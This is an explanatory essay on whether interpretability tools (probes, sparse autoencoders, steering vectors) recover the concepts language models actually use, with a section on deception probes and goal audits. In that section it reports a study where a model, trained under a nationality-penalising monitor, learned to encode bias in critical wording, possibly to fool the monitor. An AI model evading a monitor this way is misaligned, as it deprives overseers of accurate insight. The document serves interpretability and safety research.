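# Do the Concepts That Interpretability Finds Match the Concepts Language Models Use?

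## What it would mean to find a model's concept

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often report finding a concept, meaning a pattern of numbers inside the model associated with something such as the Golden Gate Bridge or deception. People choose the name for a pattern that the model learned in training, so the name may not match what the pattern represents. A model may also have far more concepts than anyone has named. Its version of a named concept may cover different cases from ours, and a pattern that people can interpret may have no effect on what the model does. Researchers disagree about how large this gap is and how much it matters, especially for checking whether a model is lying or what it is disposed to pursue.

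A concept here is whatever inside the model lets it treat certain cases alike across contexts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a similar definition. In their example, "financial institution" is a concept but the word "bank" is not, because it can also mean the edge of a river. They add that a concept need not have a natural human description.

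### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, thousands of numbers long in a large model. That list is an activation, or activation vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds to a running activation vector instead of replacing it. The running vector is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

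h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately, and its individual units are the model's neurons. The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers added, which makes it a convenient place to look for concepts.

An activation with 8,000 numbers is a point in a space of 8,000 dimensions, so researchers can talk about directions in it. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model encodes each concept as one direction, and an activation as a sum of a few such directions:

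h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a concept's direction and each α is the strength of that concept in the text. The idea came from earlier work on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". How well that pattern held depended on which test was used. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and under 30 per cent in a larger one. They argue that a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the data.

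The weak form of the hypothesis covers only some concepts, and Barez and colleagues find good support for it. The strong form covers all concepts and has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

A second hypothesis, superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than its space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. A space of 8,000 dimensions has only 8,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a model presumably needs more concepts than that. Slight overlap is easy to achieve in a high-dimensional space because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) gives 0.011 as the value expected by chance for its 70-billion-parameter Llama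 model. Under superposition, a single neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. Many such neurons exist, but Barez and colleagues caution that they can also arise in networks that have neurons to spare, so their existence doesn't establish superposition.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three claims that the word "linear" covers: a simple classifier can read a concept from an activation, pushing the activation along a direction changes the output, and activations are sums of such directions. Each of the field's basic tools relies on one of these claims.

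A probe is a simple classifier. Researchers collect text with and without some property, record the model's activations, and train the probe to predict the label from them. High accuracy can mislead, because a probe may just memorise which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a control task, training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its score from the first probe's.

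A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. Features have no names, so researchers usually show another language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask it for a description. Early work labelled neurons in the same way, but few of the descriptions scored well on its own test. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that when a second model had to predict a neuron's activity from its description, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more out of 1.

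Steering means adding, removing or swapping a direction while the model runs, and watching how its behaviour changes. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge. The direction can come from an SAE, from a probe, or from averaging and subtracting activations. The last method is the usual way to make a concept vector, which is a direction computed to stand for a concept.

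### Coverage, content and use

A tool can match a model's concepts in three different senses, and success in one guarantees little about the others.

Coverage is how many of the model's concepts a method finds. Probes have poor coverage because a probe can only find a concept that somebody thought to label. SAEs don't need a fixed list of concepts, but their coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a full inventory of a model's concepts to count against. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train models with named concepts built in. They use "coverage" for a quantity that is easier to measure, the share of a model's prediction that the named concepts account for. This measure is useful, but it could be high even when many rarely used concepts haven't been found.

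Content is whether the thing found applies in the same cases as the model's concept and has the same internal structure. Lee and colleagues recount work on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers first probed the model for which squares held black stones and which held white, and got 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When they relabelled the same squares as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Stopping at the first probe would have left them with a wrong idea of how the model represents the board. A finding can also miss a concept's structure. For example, a direction might pick out every mention of Thursday but miss the circular arrangement of days that places Thursday between Wednesday and Friday.

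A model uses what researchers found in it if it computes with it. Under the weakest notion of representation in *Use and usability* (2026), an internal state represents anything it carries information about, as a heart rate represents excitement, even if nothing downstream depends on that state. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) requires more. Part of the model must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering that part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. A probe tests only the first of these conditions.

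*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) shows that a language model contains information about how words are related, but leaves open whether the model uses it. At the best layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe recognised pairs of opposites such as "happy" and "sad" with 98 per cent accuracy. Deleting or inserting a small set of SAE features reliably changed the probe's classification. Diera and Scherp did not measure the effect on the model's own output, and they explicitly make no claim about it.

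A model can also compute with a variable whose label is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues describe a variable that encodes "sports" mixed with information about gender. Because the model uses this variable, an engineer could predict exactly how editing it would change the output, even though the label "sports" would be incomplete. In a real case of partial success, researchers have found one direction in the residual stream that makes a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. Barez and colleagues point out that this does not make it the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

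### A vector for deception

Suppose a researcher wants a model's concept of deception. The standard recipe starts with a pile of responses in which the model lies and a pile in which it is honest. The researcher records the residual stream at one layer, often a middle one, averages over the tokens of each response, then averages over each pile and subtracts:

d = (average activation on lies) − (average activation on honest statements)

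Suppose each activation has two numbers. If the lies average (3, 1) and the honest statements average (1, 1), then d is (2, 0). The second number is zero because the two averages don't differ there. To score a new response, the researcher scales d to length one and takes its dot product with the response's activation. A higher score means the response is more lie-like. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) builds vectors of this form from characters that a model role-plays, some deceptive and some honest.

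Everything that does differ stays in. If activations really are sums of concept directions, the subtraction works out as

d = Σ (average αᵢ on lies − average αᵢ on honest statements) φᵢ

so every concept whose average strength differs between the piles enters the vector, in proportion to the difference. If the lies are also more hedged, or shorter, or follow an order to deceive, the vector contains hedging, brevity and orders to deceive. Calling the result "deception" is a bet that the piles differ in nothing else that matters.

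That bet looks risky with one common kind of training data, described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The same factual sentence, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the…", follows an instruction either to be honest or to be deceptive. Researchers discard the last five tokens so that the activations come from before the sentence becomes true or false. They then train a classifier instead of subtracting averages, but the same difficulty arises. Only the instruction differs between the two sides, so "told to deceive" describes the contrast at least as well as "lying". The two labels coincide only for a model that always lies when told to and never lies when told to be honest. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the rate of agreement as ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂], where d₁ and d₂ are the rates of lying under honest and deceptive instructions. For a model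 that lied 10 per cent of the time in the first case and 70 per cent in the second, the labels would agree 80 per cent of the time.

At least four candidate concepts fit instructed lies and instructed honesty. They come apart on other cases:

| What the model does | "False statement" | "Told to deceive" | "Deception as a topic" | "Trying to create a false belief" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies on instruction | yes | yes | yes | arguably |
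| Tells the truth on instruction | no | no | no | no |
| Plays a flat-earther | yes | no | no | disputed |
| Makes an honest mistake | yes | no | no | no |
| Hides a damaging fact, unprompted | no | no | no | yes |
| Summarises a fraud trial | no | no | yes | no |

Researchers disagree about whether a model's false statements in role-play count as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. They think it is unclear whether a model in a deceptive role has any such aim or is merely following an instruction inside a fiction. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would consistently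 say, even in role-play. They do so on safety grounds, since the user hears the same falsehood either way. Two teams could therefore run the same vector on the same transcript of a model playing a flat-earther and disagree about whether its result was correct.

Telling a lie from an honest error requires evidence about what the model believes, because the false sentence can be the same in both cases. If all the honest examples are true and all the lying examples are false, subtracting one set from the other can't separate lying from being wrong. The usual remedy is to check what the model answers when it has no reason to lie. Al Zami and colleagues use a stricter control that also keeps the wording fixed. In their data, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replies "I do not know the answer." 78 times when it has shown that it does know and 112 times honestly. At the model's middle layer, their role-play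 vectors separated the two groups no better than random directions can. A different vector, built by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, did separate such replies on two of four models and narrowly on a third. The distinction could therefore be read from some models, but the vectors named for deception mostly followed the wording of the reply.

Omission is hard to detect because there is no false sentence to find. Luikham computed separate vectors for fabrication and omission, each from two sources: deception that the prompt instructed, and unprompted deception in scenarios that rewarded it. The cosine similarity between the instructed and unprompted vectors was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Both figures are far above chance but far below 1, so the vectors are related but not identical. The difference was large in practice. A classifier trained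 on instructed deception to sort responses into fabrication, omission and honesty correctly labelled 39 per cent of the unprompted omissions, when guessing would get a third. The test covered only one model, and another language model labelled the responses, but this is a poor early result for a vector meant to detect unprompted deception.

The simplest example is a model reading about a lie. A model that summarises a fraud trial must represent deception somehow, even though it isn't deceiving anyone. Al Zami and colleagues list deception-related scenarios among the things earlier probes detected instead of lying.

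On coverage, Natarajan and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a model has a single concept of deception. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one. Across ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.69, the best single replacement 0.72, and probes matched to the kind of deception in each dataset 0.80. The last figure is inflated because the team chose each matched probe using the same data they scored it on, but the gap still suggests that the word "deception" covers several partly separate patterns in the model.

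The activations that best reveal a concept to a probe can also differ from those that yield the best vectors for changing the model's behaviour. In Luikham's experiments, a probe on the final token of the prompt could barely detect that unprompted deception would follow (53 per cent balanced accuracy, where chance is 50). Yet vectors computed at that same token worked best for steering. Adding the vector for unprompted fabrication raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 46 out of 100.

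### From concepts to goals

A goal consists of concepts plus a disposition to bring something about or to avoid it. The goal "Never deceive the user" contains the concepts of deceiving and of the user. A model could follow this goal perfectly under its own versions of those concepts while doing things its developers would call deception. A goal audit investigates what a model is disposed to pursue, including aims it does not state, so an auditor who misidentifies the concepts in a goal also misidentifies the goal.

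An auditor might find that a model reliably steers away from whatever the "deception" vector measures, and conclude that the model aims to be honest. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many published probes of this kind strongly track whether a response complies with instructions. If the auditor's vector does too, the evidence instead supports the conclusion that the model aims to be obedient, which leads to the same behaviour as honesty unless someone orders the model to lie.

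Smith and colleagues discuss a trained model with the same ambiguity. It summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language. It may represent the monitor and write to fool it, or it may have only a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities, with no concept of a monitor. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is likelier because the training was so narrow. Both explanations fit the summaries, but they predict different behaviour if someone removed the monitor or replaced it with a human.

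### The views and the disputes

The most optimistic view of the gap is that the missing concepts are already directions in the activations, and that larger SAE dictionaries will find them. Others think single directions are the wrong shape, because many concepts lie on curves or surfaces that a set of directions splits into pieces. Some researchers have returned to individual neurons and argue that they are easier to interpret than superposition would suggest. Others distinguish the concepts a model can put into a word from the rest of what it represents about them. Natural language autoencoders replace single labels with full-sentence descriptions of an activation, written by a model trained for the task. A more pessimistic view is that some of a model's concepts have no human words. Some safety researchers reply that they don't need complete recovery, since a partial tool can still catch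 a dangerous model.

Three disputes test these views. The first is whether a probe tracks the concept it is named for. The second is whether steering a model with a vector shows that the model's concept has been found. The third, and hardest, is what an auditor can conclude about a model's goals when the concepts found so far are incomplete.

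## Larger dictionaries as the way to the missing concepts

The simplest explanation for a concept that researchers can't find in a model is that their dictionary was too small. If the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is right, the missing concepts are directions like the others, and a small SAE leaves them out because they rarely occur. Wider dictionaries trained on more data should then find rarer and rarer concepts until few are missing. Larger dictionaries do find rarer concepts, but results so far cast doubt on whether they will eventually find nearly all of them.

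### The training objective

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a strength fᵢ for each dictionary entry, and most of these strengths are zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that entry's direction dᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant vector b, to give a reconstruction x̂:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

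‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

This version of the loss comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic report that introduced the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. With that term alone, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of entries, and the result would be no easier to read than the activation itself. The second term, the sparsity penalty, adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active feature, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the entry's direction, prevents the SAE from using tiny strengths and very long directions to get the same reconstruction with almost no penalty. Many later SAEs replace the penalty with a hard limit. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k strongest features on each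 token and sets the rest to zero.

Under this formula, training keeps a dictionary entry if it lowers the average error by more than it adds to the penalty, whether or not the entry corresponds to a concept. An entry for something that occurs once in a million tokens can lower the average error only slightly, so small dictionaries fill up with entries for common things first.

### Dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4

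Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The two larger dictionaries found new concepts, including a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

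The team tested how complete the largest dictionary was by checking it for families of concepts that the model knew. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

They then compared how often a concept's name occurs in training text with whether the concept had a feature, using 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Frequently mentioned elements nearly always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. About 65 per cent of the dictionary's 34 million features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live features. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion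 tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

This is the best evidence for the scale view, since it predicts which concepts a dictionary will miss and how much larger the dictionary would have to be to include them. But Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains, and that finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more computing power than it took to train the model.

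A dictionary can represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" can together represent New York City, and some of the boroughs that lack their own features may be represented the same way. But someone searching the dictionary for one of these concepts would have to know which combination to look for.

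A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) described a dictionary of 16 million features and gave a more direct measure of what it left out. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model performed like one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power, so the discarded part of the activations mattered to its output. OpenAI thought a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

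Wider dictionaries also need more varied data, because an SAE can't learn a feature that never occurs in its training activations. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) show that if samples were independent, a concept that occurs with probability p would be absent from a set of U activations with probability (1 − p)ᵁ. Their largest training set held 1.28 billion activations, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have a 28 per cent chance of being absent from it. If the concept were absent, training repeatedly on the same activations wouldn't help the SAE learn it.

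In their experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each doubling of the dictionary raised explained variance by about two or three percentage points at the largest training budget. It also roughly doubled the number of distinct activations needed to get the benefit. A curve fitted to 96 training runs has this form:

explained variance = 0.76 − (a loss from limited width) − (a loss from limited data)

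Both losses shrink towards zero as width and data grow, so 0.76 is the ceiling on the fraction of variance explained. The best SAE in those runs reached 0.72. If the curve holds far beyond the sizes tested, even an enormous dictionary would leave about a quarter unexplained. The ceiling depends on how many features may be active at once, which was 32 per token in these runs. A different SAE design with about 100 active features reached 0.76 with a dictionary of only 32,000, but each of its reconstructions had three times as many parts to interpret.

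### Tests with a known list of concepts

No one has a full list of Claude's concepts to check a dictionary against, but the possible states of a game board can be listed. In 2024 one researcher trained a small Othello model, like the one in which probes had worked better with "mine" and "yours" than with black and white. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, the player's own or the opponent's, which makes 192 possible board features. Probes detected 180 of them with an AUC above 0.9, failing only on the four squares in the centre. The researcher then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the same layer and checked whether any single feature could do as well as each probe. Only nine could, and all of them detected whether a square was empty, not whose stone was on it.

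Readers quickly found weaknesses in the test. Their suggestions to use an earlier layer and let the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's raised the count from 9 to 33. The model was also poorly trained, with an error rate of 5 per cent in predicting legal moves, compared with 0.01 per cent for an earlier Othello model. But another group reported very similar results on that better model, so poor training probably wasn't the main cause of the low count.

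A deeper objection was that researchers don't choose which units a model uses. The SAE had found a feature that switched on when five squares in a row were white. If such runs are common, a dictionary can describe each one with a single entry instead of five, and it isn't wrong to do so. But probes had shown that the state of individual squares could also be read from the model's activations. The experimenter argued that an SAE can find plenty of interpretable features and still miss the ones a person is looking for. The result from one small model shows that this can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens in a model like Claude.

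Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true units were known. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. Some directions occurred about once in 16 samples and others about once in 300,000, to imitate the long tail of rare concepts in real text. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 entries and the correct level of sparsity. All four SAE designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

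This result is stronger evidence against the scale view than the Othello one, because these dictionaries had room for every concept and still missed most of them. More training data might have helped with the rarest directions, but a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since even when all the directions were equally common, one design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 out of 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. The result also suggests that explained variance is a poor guide to coverage, because dictionaries with the same score of 0.71 had recovery rates of 7 per cent and 43 per cent.

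### The error that wider dictionaries do not remove

If missing concepts were the only problem, an SAE's error would consist of directions that it hadn't learned yet, and widening the dictionary would gradually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by splitting the error in two. "Dark matter" is their name for whatever an SAE fails to explain. They fitted a matrix B that predicts the error as well as possible from the original activation, so that

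x = x̂ + Bx + n

Here Bx is the linear error and n is the nonlinear error, the part that no such matrix can predict. The split is useful because unlearned features should show up mostly in the linear error. A direction missing from the dictionary is still a direction in x, so a matrix can extract it.

About half of the error was linear. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, with the number of active features held fixed, this linear part shrank as dictionaries grew. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant over several orders of magnitude in dictionary size. In other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. Larger SAEs also failed on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

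Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of its target unexplained, against 54 per cent for the other, and its features were less interpretable, as one would expect if that part contained fewer undiscovered directions. To test whether the encoder was at fault, they also searched more thoroughly for the best combination of existing dictionary entries on each token. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

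The nonlinear error damages the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise. But its size doesn't measure how many concepts are undiscovered, because the error is defined as what remains after subtracting the SAE's output, and some of it may come from the SAE rather than the model. The experiment does undermine the assumption that wider dictionaries will eventually explain everything, at least in middle layers and at a fixed sparsity.

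### Splitting and absorption

Some of the extra entries in a wider dictionary subdivide old concepts instead of adding new ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest dictionary trained on Claude had one San Francisco feature, the 4-million-feature dictionary had two, and the largest had eleven. Splitting makes it hard to say how many concepts a dictionary contains, but it needn't mislead anyone. In one SAE for a Gemma model, one feature responded to words starting with a capital L and another to words starting with a lowercase l, and a researcher could use them separately or combine them.

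Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in another Gemma SAE that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the model could spell "short" correctly. A feature for the word "short" was active instead.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the activation on the word "short" is their sum. If the dictionary has one entry for each direction, both entries are active at strength 1 on "short", so the penalty is 2λ. Suppose instead that the "short" entry points along the sum, which has length √2, and the "starts with S" entry stays off when the word is "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, but only one entry is active, at strength √2, so the penalty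 is √2λ, or about 1.41λ. The second dictionary scores better on the training objective, even though its "starts with S" entry misses a word that starts with S. The same thing can happen whenever one concept always comes with a more general one.

Chanin and colleagues checked that the real SAE had done this. The direction of the "short" feature contained a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as in the main feature. On the word "short", the feature was active about five times as strongly, which made up the difference. Switching off the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but this effect was no longer significant when the team removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction beforehand.

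They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Widening a dictionary can therefore add rare concepts while making the features for general ones less dependable. More varied training data does not reliably reduce absorption. In experiments by Koriagin and colleagues, it improved reconstruction, but absorption rose at two of the three dictionary sizes. Absorption could be a serious problem for an auditor, because a feature labelled "deception" might be active on nearly every example anyone checks but inactive on one specific kind of lie that a narrower feature has absorbed.

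### Different runs, different features

If SAEs uncovered a fixed list of concepts, two SAEs trained on the same data should find much the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on identical data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an SAE with 131,000 features on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, only 30 per cent of features were shared. For a smaller SAE on a much smaller model, 42 per cent were shared, and across nine runs about 35 per cent of the features appeared in only one.

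Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable features that another would have found. Wider dictionaries overlapped less, which is a difficulty for the scale view. Longer training increased the overlap, as did using the older kind of sparsity penalty instead of TopK. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but doesn't give an exhaustive list of the features a model uses.

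Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a partial reply. They trained 96 SAEs on the small model GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature came back. On average a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Removing stable features hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Unstable features also tended to respond to trivial things. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, against 11 per cent for stable features. Although the individual features changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space, as one would expect if some concepts take up several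 dimensions that an SAE can divide in more than one way.

This is reassuring about most of a dictionary, but less so about its rare features. Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. If the scale view is right, the missing concepts should be among the rare features.

Checking that the features make sense doesn't settle the matter either. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts held at random values, including one whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and did nearly as well on tests of probing and editing. This shows that a sensible description is weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own units. It doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the starting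 point still leaves some room for learning.

### Better dictionaries instead of bigger ones

Defenders of SAEs can accept much of this and reply that the method needs improving. One option is to train a specialised dictionary on text where the rare concepts are common. Virology papers mention viral proteins far more often than the general web does, so if the frequency rule from Claude carries over, a much smaller dictionary would be large enough to include them. The Claude results don't settle whether it would, because Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to Claude's own training data. They couldn't tell whether the important factor was a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data or in Claude's. Somebody also has to choose which specialism to look at, and having to choose what to look for is the main weakness of probes.

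Other researchers have changed the design. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, and the smallest must reconstruct the activation by itself before the larger ones add detail. This encourages the SAE to keep general concepts intact, and *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites the design as a response to absorption. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, it recovered a few more directions of medium frequency but lost some of the most common ones. It was among the three designs that stayed below 10 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success addressing instability. They pooled the features from many runs, kept the ones that recurred most often and built a new SAE from them, which explained nearly as much variance as a normal one.

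Costa and Tolooshams also answer a worry about width itself. Adding directions to a space of fixed size forces them to overlap more, which might seem to limit how large a dictionary can usefully be. They point out that two overlapping features interfere only when both are active on the same token, and measure the interference as

overlap × how often both are active × how strongly

In experiments, SAEs with the tightest constraints reduced overlap mainly among features that were active together, so crowding alone is a weak argument against larger dictionaries.

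In practice, dictionary size no longer seems to be the main concern. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o, about an eighth as many as the one for GPT-4 a year earlier. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has cut back its work on SAEs, but Anthropic still finds them valuable. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), its researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and look at which features were active. Some of these features point to more general tendencies, such as distress or an awareness of being evaluated, and can then be used to monitor other transcripts. For this purpose, a dictionary has to contain useful leads but doesn't have to be complete.

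A common practical problem now is having too many features. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or the choice of particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. They compared it with an ordinary SAE, both trained on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a conversation in which a chatbot wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

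Another language model judged the two kinds of SAE on a larger set of turns. It preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description 77 per cent of the time. But when it had to identify the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the turn-averaged features and 95 per cent with the ordinary ones, which often contained exact words from the text.

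## Concepts as curved shapes rather than single directions

A dictionary of directions can only describe a model completely if the model's concepts are directions. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024), who was working on SAEs at Google DeepMind, questioned whether they are. The strong feature hypothesis claims that all or nearly all of the concepts a model uses are directions, which is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together, these claims imply that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely.

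Either claim could be true without the other. A model might work entirely with directions, some of which mean nothing to people. Smith gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a loop. It has a clear purpose in the program but matches nothing in the input or output.

Smith also argued that a wider dictionary can give a worse description. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough SAE could instead learn one feature for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square", giving nine features rather than six. All nine would be easy to interpret, but they wouldn't show that the model represents colour and shape separately.

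A model may also know something without having a direction for it. Smith took this idea, called tacit representation, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, a chess program might move knights correctly because of how its parts work together, even though no part represents the rule. This possibility weakens an argument for larger dictionaries, which is that Claude could name London boroughs that had no feature. The missing features are evidence of undiscovered directions only if a model must have a direction for everything it knows.

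In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title and that the field had since moved away from the strong hypothesis. When someone asked in the comments what would be evidence against the hypothesis, Smith cited the circle on which some models arrange the days of the week.

### The days of the week

A circle is a simple example of a manifold, a curved, low-dimensional shape on which the representations of related values lie. Put the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Neighbouring days are 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart, which puts Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Two directions span all seven days:

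day = cos θ · d₁ + sin θ · d₂

Here θ is the day's angle. A researcher who found d₁ and d₂ could describe the whole circle, although neither direction represents a day.

An SAE is more likely to learn one feature per day than two directions, because the sparsity penalty favours it. With seven features, one is active at strength 1 on each day, so the penalty is λ. With two directions, taking the absolute value of negative strengths, the penalty averages about 1.27λ. The seven features reconstruct every day perfectly and have obvious names, but the names don't show that Thursday comes between Wednesday and Friday. Only the angles between the features' directions show that.

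Adding vectors also gives odd results on a circle. Adding the full Thursday vector to Wednesday gives (−1.12, 1.41), which points halfway between the two days and, with a length of 1.80, is well off the circle. Adding the difference, Thursday minus Wednesday, does turn Wednesday into Thursday, but the same vector doesn't move every day forward by one. Added to Saturday, it gives a vector of length 1.76 that points back towards Friday instead of on to Sunday.

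In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE features with similar directions and plotted what each group reconstructed. They counted a shape as a single multi-dimensional feature only if it couldn't be split into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might.

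To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave Mistral and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. The researchers then moved the prompt's day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, about as many as guessing would, so finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

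Engels and colleagues also moved the point to other distances from the centre, up to twice the radius, and the results suggested that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. If so, adding the Thursday vector to Wednesday goes wrong mainly because the sum points halfway between the two days, and less because it is too long.

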